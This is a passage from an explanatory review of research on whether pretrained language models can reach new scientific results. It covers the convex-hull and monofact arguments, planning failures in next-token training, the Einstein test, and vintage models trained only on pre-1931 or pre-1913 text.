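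Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by fine-tuning GPT-2 on text that simulated experts wrote about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts shared errors but wrote mainly about their specialities, the model answered almost every question correctly given enough experts, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

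In a third test, Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the question was where the company's founder was born. The model could give nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because each step was then something an expert had known. This fits Christiano's suggestion that models do some of their best thinking by writing out human steps.

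### What this implies for discovery

A vote can make a model better than every author without producing anything new, because the answer it selects is already the most common one, so someone must have written it or something very like it. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not. A chess model plays whole games that nobody has played before, but it does so by avoiding mistakes that other players had learned to avoid. A model that selects among experts can answer more kinds of question than any one of them, but its answers still come from the text it was trained on.

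Combining known facts can produce a new result. If one paper reports that an acid dissolves a certain mineral, and another that a fungus makes that acid, a model might infer that the fungus can dissolve the mineral. This would be a discovery if it were true and nobody had written it. A base model was trained on far more papers than any scientist has read, so it may be able to find many such results. But Abreu and colleagues found that their models did worst at this ability, and they cite earlier work in which larger models were no better at combining facts they already knew.

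Their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires a method that none of its sources had. A chess model trained on beginners' games would show this if it regularly used a tactic that appeared in none of them. Pretraining rewards a new method whenever it improves predictions, so the objective doesn't rule this out. But gradient descent has to reach the method in small steps, which Yudkowsky doubted it could do for deep science. Even when O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a network only on factoring, it did not find a good method.

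## What theory says about reaching truths outside the training data

A network's failure to find a good factoring method is weak evidence about what a much larger network could find, so some researchers have looked for arguments that would apply to networks of any size.

### The convex hull

The most sweeping claim is that a language model cannot leave the region its training data covers. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) say in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a model cannot reliably do a task that requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model has not picked up from its text, or knowledge of something that first became available after the training data ends. They argue that a bigger model, more data or a better prompt would not help with such a task.

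The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages:

x = w_1 x_1 + … + w_N x_N, where every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. To apply this to text, a researcher turns each passage into a list of numbers and treats it as a point, with one dimension for each number. Any mixture of the old points stays inside the hull. Kimuya and colleagues think a language model can only mix points in this way.

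In a space with many dimensions, nearly every new point is outside the convex hull of the training data. A point is outside if some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training point. Suppose a doctor has measured a thousand patients. If the doctor records only height, the next patient will almost certainly fall within the known range. But if the doctor records 200 things about each patient and considers every possible weighted sum, such as height minus twice the pulse rate, the next patient is almost sure to exceed all the previous patients on at least one of them.

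*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about when a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of earlier points. If the points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, and d is large, this requires more than about 2^(d/2)/d earlier points, or 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Modern language models typically use at least 512 numbers to represent a token. For 512 dimensions, the theorem requires about 2 × 10^74 points, far more than the 3 × 10^14 tokens in the stock of public text.

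Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues ran images through a trained recognition network and kept 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers it produced for each image. They then counted how many new images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
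| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks recognise new images of these kinds very well, so being outside the hull evidently doesn't stop them.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the raw number of dimensions is misleading. The last layer of some small image classifiers produced 128 numbers per image, but a second network could compress these to eight or even four with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most new images were inside the hull of the training examples. Even there, being inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the classifier got an image right, and closeness to the training examples was a better one.

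This supports a weaker claim than the one about the hull: networks do worse on things unlike anything they have seen. It also means that the claim about the hull depends on the choice of space, which Kimuya and colleagues don't specify. Their condition doesn't separate discoveries from routine work whether the space has many dimensions or few. If it has hundreds, the condition rules out ordinary tasks such as recognising a new photograph. If it has only a few, a new theorem might well be inside the hull, because a good representation puts problems with the same underlying structure close together.

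The other two conditions also have problems. The one about causal reasoning depends on what the model has learned, so it amounts to saying that a model can't do what it hasn't learned to do. The one about time, read literally, rules out every new proof, since a new proof only becomes available after the training data ends. But AI models have already contributed to new mathematics, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, as Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Those models had extensive post-training, so they are poor evidence about base models. They do count against Kimuya and colleagues, who hold that post-training leaves the basic mechanism of next-token prediction unchanged.

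The team's own experiment tested one model, GPT-5.2, on one electrical circuit. The team asked the model for measurements of a short circuit protected by diodes and compared its output with real data. In one version, the model wrote a program to generate the numbers. The program calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current, so its data obeyed Ohm's law to within 5 × 10^−17 ohms, which is only rounding error. The real data were off by about 6 × 10^−3 ohms. When the team gave the model the full laboratory procedure, the voltages it produced all stayed below 0.3 volts, outside the range where the diodes matter.

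These are good reasons not to let a model invent laboratory data. But a physicist who had never seen the equipment could not have supplied its exact noise either, and one failure on one circuit can't establish a limit on all models.

### Facts that appear only once

A more careful argument uses statistics instead of geometry, and it began as an explanation of why models make things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. No rule determines these facts, so a model that hasn't read one cannot work it out. A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is a monofact. If each training example contains one fact, the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of examples.

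The monofact rate estimates how much the training data leave out. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear only once in the list. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The reasoning is that a sighting picked at random from the list can stand in for the next one. Its species is missing from the rest of the list if it appeared only once, which is true of 200 sightings in 1,000. A bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* implies that with a million independent examples, the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the truth at least 95% of the time.

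Now take a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur. If 20% of future statements will be new, the model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never read. It can't tell which of these are true. Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. Their simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

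hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that nobody else mentions, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about. The argument does not cover facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523.

These assumptions leave almost no room for discovery. If there are a billion falsehoods for every truth, and no unseen statement is more plausible than another, only one in a billion of the model's new statements will be true. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) restates a looser version of the assumption, in which some unseen statements can be up to r times likelier than average. With r = 1,000, about one new statement in a million could be true, which is still too few to be useful. But the result comes entirely from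 an assumption that fits facts about what people ate for lunch better than it fits science. A chemist who has read about thousands of compounds considers some unseen formulas more likely to be stable than others.

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into two groups. Each statement in the first group, the candidates, has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The remaining statements are arbitrary, and the old assumption still applies to them.

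Let f(s) be the probability that the model writes statement s, and f(C) the total for the whole candidate band. The probability that the model writes a true candidate, which counts as a discovery, is on average

Σ f(s) P(s is true) = γ f(C)

Here γ is the average chance that a candidate is true, weighted by how often the model writes each one. An average of numbers between α and β must also be between α and β. The remaining (1 − γ) f(C) goes to false candidates, so

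α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries / false candidates = γ/(1 − γ) ≤ β/(1 − β)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the model makes at least one discovery for every 19 false candidates and at most three for every seven. A model that proposes only near-certainties will have a higher ratio of discoveries to false candidates, but its discoveries will not be surprising.

To find how often discoveries occur overall, the team adds the monofact rate μ. Provided that the model does not lump candidates together with familiar statements when it assigns probabilities, the two bounds are

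discovery probability ≤ β (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N))

discovery probability ≥ α (1 − ρ) (μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N))

Here c is the calibration error, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted risk that a bound fails. The quantity e^(−m) is an upper limit on the number of truths per arbitrary statement. The leakage ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the candidate band.

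Suppose that the monofact rate is 0.2 and the leakage 0.5, that α and β are 0.05 and 0.3 as before, and that the error terms are zero. The upper bound is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the lower bound is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005. On average, a discovery would take between 17 and 200 samples. The upper bound is generous because it counts every unseen statement as a candidate. If exactly 200 of the model's next 1,000 statements are unseen and half of those are candidates, it will make between 5 and 30 discoveries, along with 170 to 195 false statements. That is too many statements for a laboratory that needs a week for each test, but a computer that checks proofs could handle them easily.

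Given its assumptions, the argument is sound, and it removes the apparent proof that calibrated models cannot discover anything. It does not explain how a network would recognise good candidates. The conclusion depends almost entirely on α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues admit are hard to estimate. Their definitions also count a statement as true only if it had some chance of appearing in the source text, so a truth that none of its writers would ever have written counts as a hallucination. The theorem therefore applies to results that those writers might have reached next.

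### Testing the effect of monofacts

The team tested the theory by changing the monofact rate of the training data. In the materials task, a model receives a list of elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms with their identities removed, and must give the exact chemical formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. A monofact here was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example.

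Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of test materials for which at least one of 16 answers from gpt-oss-20b was correct:

| Monofact rate | With atomic positions | Without atomic positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
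| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

In the genomics task, the models received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and the desired changes in activity in three human cell lines, and had to name the single edit that produces those changes. The models trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 with reasoning. A sequence counted as a monofact if it did not overlap any other example by more than 150 letters. Success rose steadily with the monofact rate in both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

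To separate the effect of monofacts from that of more varied data, the team built materials sets that always had 5,000 combinations of elements in 10,000 examples and changed only how many combinations appeared once. Success still rose with the monofact rate. The benefit disappeared when the model went over the second batch of examples three or five times. The model's calibration also got worse, most of all where monofacts were common, as expected from the theory. Developers who reuse text because they are running out of it might therefore make their models less capable of discovery, though nobody has tested this in pretraining.

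The effect is real but modest, since gpt-oss-20b still reached about three quarters of its best score with no monofacts. The theorem also assumes that the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, but the later materials contained a noticeably different mix of elements. On unused materials from the 2024 copy, discoveries and false answers rose together, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, nearly all the answers were unseen formulas whatever the monofact rate, and more monofacts turned some of the false answers into correct ones, which is better than the theory guarantees.

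A higher monofact rate in the genomics data tended to improve the materials results, but only if the training included materials data too. If this holds for pretraining, adding rare records from a field would help a model make discoveries in that field more than adding familiar text would.

### Answers that need a plan before the first word

A network could fail to find a truth that is among the plausible candidates if training never teaches it how to find it. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, using a puzzle that looks very easy.

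The puzzle is a star-shaped map in which several paths lead out from a centre. Suppose the centre is 7, one path goes through 2 and 9 to 4, and another goes through 5 and 8 to 1. The network reads the connections in random order (9→4, 7→5, 2→9 and so on), then the start, 7, and the goal, 4. It has to write the path 7, 2, 9, 4. Only the first step, from 7 to 2, is difficult. A person would find it by tracing the path backwards from the goal.

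During training the network sees the correct path up to each point. To predict what follows 2, it only has to find the connection that begins with 2, and this trick works at every step except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. A network that has learned the trick has no loss on the later steps, but it has to guess between two paths on the first step, where its loss is 0.69.

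After that, only the first step provides a training signal for tracing the path backwards, and that signal is weak because the network's guess doesn't improve until every backward step is right. If there are five steps and ten possible operations for each, only one of 100,000 combinations lowers the loss, and gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress.

The experiments matched the argument's prediction. Networks trained on 200,000 maps learned them perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they chose the right path no more often than chance, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. A pretrained GPT-2 Large did no better, and neither did Mamba, which isn't a transformer. But even small networks learned to solve the puzzle when they had to write the path backwards from the goal.

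The failure is in the search for a perfect predictor, not in the loss itself. A perfect predictor would get the first step right, since that lowers the loss by 0.69. The failed search is a concrete case of the missing "incremental pathway" that Yudkowsky described in 2021. More examples do not remove the trick, and getting around it by brute force takes a lot of computing power, because each extra step multiplies the number of combinations.

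Scientific writing has some of the same structure. A proof may begin by choosing a number for reasons that become clear only three pages later, and papers usually leave out the failed attempts that led to the choice. A network might learn to follow such proofs without learning how to begin one. But people also publish lecture notes, worked solutions and long discussions in which the reasoning comes before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that networks can learn hard tasks from text that spells out the intermediate steps. The small plans that researchers have found in base models, for rhymes and for "an accountant", also show that models learn to look ahead at least a little from ordinary text.

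Changing the training task can fix the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct path from the network during training, so it had to predict all the steps from the map alone. This worked on some of the easier maps, and the network learned the last steps first. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also reports success on a map with two paths when the network predicts several tokens at once. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this method failed on a map with five paths of five points, but that training the network to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy.

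Other repairs work on the network's internal state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next state as well as the next token. They solved close to 100% of the puzzles on every map shape tested. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues let a network run several steps ahead internally before choosing a token, and it did much better than ordinary networks on mazes and Sudoku.

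All these methods still train on fixed text and don't reward the network for influencing anything. A developer could therefore reduce this weakness without reinforcement learning, and the argument that pretraining doesn't reward goals would still apply. But the network would plan better, which would make it more useful to anyone who turned it into an agent.

### Original combinations

The star puzzle has one right answer, whereas a scientist's search for a new idea has many. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed tasks closer to that search. They compare these tasks to writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" first, even though the word comes last.

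In one task, a network reads many short sequences of the form child, child, parent, taken from an invented family tree. It then has to write new sequences in which the two children share the parent. It may have seen each child separately but never the two together. In a second task, the network must find three points that are all connected to one another. Two more tasks involve building new patterns that obey a hidden rule.

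The score is

number of different samples that are valid and not in the training data / total number of samples

If a network writes 100 samples and 40 are valid, but 15 of those are copies from the training data and another 5 are repeats, 20 samples count and the network scores 0.20.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the four tasks. It scored higher and copied less when it had to predict the whole sequence without seeing the earlier tokens. Diffusion models also tended to be more original than next-token predictors. Next-token training had failed completely on the star puzzle, but here it did produce new combinations, though it needed more data to do it well.

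This is mildly encouraging for a very large base model, which would have more training data. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a less encouraging result, that ordinary transformers find routes reliably when the training data contained them but do much worse when they have to join pieces of different routes. The invented family tree is also far simpler than science. Its new sequences follow the same pattern as the old ones, so the tasks don't test whether a model can invent a new pattern.

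Nagarajan and colleagues also found that drawing each token at random, the usual way to get varied output, may not be the best way. They trained a network with a random string of characters before each example, then gave it new random strings. It then produced varied and original samples even when it always chose the most likely token. They think this works because a network can select one idea at the start and then write it out, instead of keeping many ideas open at every token. If so, tests that use ordinary sampling could underestimate how original a network can be.

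### Forming a new hypothesis

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that language models lack something more basic than planning. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule (rain wets the street and it has rained, so the street is wet). Induction finds a rule in many cases (the street was wet after each of 20 showers, so rain probably wets streets). Abduction guesses at an explanation (the street is wet, so perhaps it has rained), and in science the guess may be a new rule. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that their structure rules out the kind of abduction that starts a new theory.

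The evidence is one case, Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1907 Einstein imagined someone falling off a roof and feeling no gravity on the way down. A physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, and built the theory on this principle.

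Almost none of the data available before general relativity conflicted with Newton's laws. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed is proportional to the pull of gravity on it, which is why all objects fall at the same rate, but Newton's laws already allowed for this. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that only reduced its prediction errors would have had hardly any left to reduce, and that adding a planet would have been a simpler fix than curving space and time. The same reasoning would apply to a base model, because pretraining reduces only prediction error.

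Zahavy grants that a modern model might well notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light, and that it could plausibly derive the final equations if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity, which a systematic search could have caught. But in Zahavy's view, the model could not have come up with the first principle.

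The point about prediction errors mixes up learning a skill with using it. A network needs errors during training to learn how to form explanations, but it does not need a new error for every explanation it later proposes. Its training text is full of detectives, doctors and scientists who meet a puzzling fact and then explain it, and a network that works out the explanation before reading it has a lower loss. So pretraining rewards abduction. It is an open question whether a skill learned this way would extend to finding a new physical principle, and the lack of data in 1907 doesn't settle it.

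Zahavy's other reason is that Einstein relied on the remembered feeling of weight, whereas a language model has only words. He quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. But people can be wrong about how they think, and the remark doesn't show that another kind of mind would need to think the same way. Books describe falling and lifts, and physics textbooks already stated that all objects fall alike. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable. This might help, but the paper reports no experiment in which it did.

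The argument is explicitly about the physical sciences. Zahavy thinks mathematics also requires a jump, but over an abstract landscape instead of a physical one, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the claim about physics. But they make it harder to believe that language models cannot perform abduction at all. Even if Zahavy is right about relativity, the limit may apply only to the rarest kind of discovery. Much of science consists of finding a new material, a new proof or an overlooked connection, which does not require replacing a basic concept such as gravity.

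Researchers could test the claim more directly by training a model only on text from before 1907 and seeing whether it can reach Einstein's principle.

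## Models trained only on old text

A modern language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of relativity, so if it states Einstein's principle it may only be repeating one of them. A vintage model is trained only on text written up to a chosen date. Researchers can check whether it reaches results first published after that date, which it can't have copied unless its training text includes a misdated document.

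Uzunoglu and colleagues used a mild version of this design when they tested modern models on materials that were added to a database after the models were trained. With a training cutoff a century earlier, researchers can test models on whole theories.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would consider it artificial general intelligence.

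The 1911 cutoff makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. Einstein had found the first principle of general relativity in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it in print to predict that gravity bends light. A model with this cutoff could have read that work. It would only have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein four more years. Zahavy thinks a language model might manage that part.

Other researchers have since developed a more detailed procedure, called the Einstein test. A committee picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and collects everything people knew before it. The system trains on this collection and receives a description of the problem scientists faced at the time. It can request experimental results, which a team of experts supplies if the equipment of the period could have produced them. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent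 to the historical discovery, or better.

Testers who describe a problem to the model know the answer, and their choice of facts can reveal much of it. Suppose physicists of the time were puzzled by 100 observations, and the testers mention only the three that turned out to matter. There are 161,700 ways to pick three observations from 100, so the testers have already done much of the search. One suggested task for a model with a 1905 cutoff is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. Special relativity predicted it, and physicists first confirmed it directly in 1938, so the question already contains one of the theory's strangest conclusions.

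It is also unclear what should count as success. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity. It gets Mercury's orbit wrong, but so did Newton's theory. It also gets the bending of starlight wrong, but astronomers did not measure that until 1919. A model that came up with Nordström's theory would fail the test despite having done excellent physics. Failure would also reveal little because hundreds of physicists had the same information in 1911, and almost none of them came close to general relativity. Testing a model on many smaller discoveries would reveal more about it than testing whether it reaches one famous result.

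In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the cost of training a new model by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asking existing models to solve them. A model that has read the solution may still recognise the reworded puzzle, which weakens the test.

### The models so far

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's training compute. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and compute.

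Talkie was about as good as its twin at basic language and arithmetic tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. About half of the knowledge gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, measuring how surprised each model was by a short description of the event and its year. The unit is bits per byte, where a byte is about one letter and a lower number means better prediction:

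| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base) | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
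| Llama 3.1 (modern, post-trained) | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For a description of 100 letters, talkie's surprise rises from about 114 bits to about 160. Every extra bit halves the probability, so talkie gives a typical later event a probability about a hundred trillion times lower than a typical earlier one. The modern model's ratio is based on only 38 events after its cutoff, so its scores by decade are a more useful comparison. They stay flat through the 20th century, so later events aren't harder to predict for a model trained on text about them.

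A low ratio can reflect ignorance rather than foresight. A model that had learned nothing about either period would also have a ratio close to 1, and TimeCapsuleLLM, which has the lowest ratio, did not answer any question about earlier events fully correctly. The ratio also does not fall as the models get larger. The two largest models predict later events best in absolute terms, but this may only mean that they write better English, and the models also differ in their cutoffs and training text.

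Levine and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Neither test shows whether a description is surprising because talkie could not predict the event or because the wording is unfamiliar. A sentence about an astronaut would be surprising to talkie even if it could have predicted that people would fly to the Moon. A better test would pair each real event with a similar one that never happened, such as the same election with the loser named as the winner, and check which one the model rates as more likely.

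Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has the most interesting cutoff, because its text stops just before quantum theory and relativity, but the model is very weak. On the harder part of a school science test used by Luo and colleagues, it scored 23.9%, when guessing would score about 25%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. If a model can't answer school science questions, its failure to work out quantum theory from the experiments of the 1890s would mean very little.

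Modern tests underrate these models somewhat. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday questions in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

Base models also contain more knowledge than their answers show. When Luo and colleagues asked about events before talkie's cutoff, the base model gave a fully correct answer 2.9% of the time and the post-trained version 34.5%. Some of the knowledge in the post-trained version's answers could have come from the modern models used in post-training, but most of it was probably already in the base model, which had not been trained to answer questions. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found a similar contrast. The talkie base model gave authentic answers a higher probability than any other model tested. But when the models had to write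 answers, it scored 20% on knowledge questions, against 98% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The probability comparison slightly favors talkie, because modern models assign low probability to old-fashioned prose even when its content is right.

### Python without computers

Talkie's most interesting result is in programming. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of several sizes a set of problems in Python, which dates from 1991, with a few other Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if any attempt worked (a metric called pass@100).

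The vintage models did far worse than modern ones of the same size, but they improved slowly and steadily as compute increased roughly a thousandfold. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether scale helps a model do something outside its period, but it covers only easy problems. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

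In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the function that decodes it by copying the first one and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but talkie had 100 attempts, so it could have passed by luck. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of copying the function and changing that sign, talkie would still have an 87% chance of passing at least once. The result would be more convincing if most of the attempts contained that change and few contained pointless changes.

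At most, talkie applied an old idea in a new notation. Books from before 1931 explain ciphers and how to undo them, and the prompt supplied the Python. This is generalisation, which critics who think models can only repeat their training text would not expect. But the model did not discover anything that people in 1930 didn't know.

*Introducing talkie* also suggests harder targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on the process behind photocopiers, but it reports no attempts at them.

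Levine and colleagues planned to release a model on the scale of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their page still described it as a plan, and every model listed in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection had 13 billion parameters. The slow improvement at Python therefore has not been confirmed in a larger model.

### How the present gets in

Keeping later knowledge out of old text is difficult. A scanned book may have a modern introduction or the wrong date in its library record. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronistic phrases, but an early version of talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

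Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff, probably from the series *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. The library's records gave the series a single date, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

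Such leaks look rare. In the events test, the vintage models showed some real knowledge of fewer than 1% of the events after their cutoffs. But one misdated physics textbook could invalidate an Einstein test, and Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as models grow. If a large model did produce general relativity, researchers would first need to search its training text for Einstein's name.

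Scanning errors cause the opposite problem by removing knowledge the model should have. Ordinary software makes many mistakes when it converts scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own transcription system from old text. The errors probably affect equations more than prose, which matters for any test about physics.

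The training data also has gaps. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, whereas Einstein published in German and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library, and 0.13% comes from the Royal Society's scientific papers.

Post-training can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they rewarded it for answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the reward stage, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Modern language models also wrote the answers used to fine-tune GPT-1900, so any correct ideas about quantum theory in the finished version's output could have come from those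 models.

Luo and colleagues were stricter. They allowed an answer into their fine-tuning data only if its words, apart from a short list such as "the" and "this", came from a passage written before 1913. Still, the base models are the ones to test for questions about pure pretraining.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Leaks and bad scans disappear if a researcher gives a network the observations themselves and leaves out the books. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary orbits. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers much else:

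F = G m M / r²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned this law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges and treated each range as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, using 20 billion tokens of this data. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

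Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's law by fine-tuning it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system and having it predict the others. A physicist who knows the forces on a planet at a few points can work out the rest from the distances, but the network predicted them poorly.

The researchers then used 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's path can't reveal its mass, because the mass cancels out of the equation of motion, so they included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within each system, the force should then have depended only on distance. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions, and on five samples of systems it found five different formulas, all absurd. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the predictions came from a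 simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

A search program returns absurd formulas like these when the numbers it has to fit follow no simple rule, so they shouldn't be taken as five laws that the network had stored. They do show that the network was not using Newton's law to predict forces, even though it predicted orbits well.

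A similar test on the board game Othello suggests why. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves were the same as on the real board. The network had kept only as much information about the board as predicting the next move required.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force test on three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's position at 450 moments, with the force filled in at ten of them and no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, yet all three models can state and explain Newton's law. A model can therefore have the law and still fail the test because it did not apply it. Nothing else suggests that the orbit network had the law, so the original conclusion about it is still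 reasonable, but a language model that fails might do well if asked the question in words.

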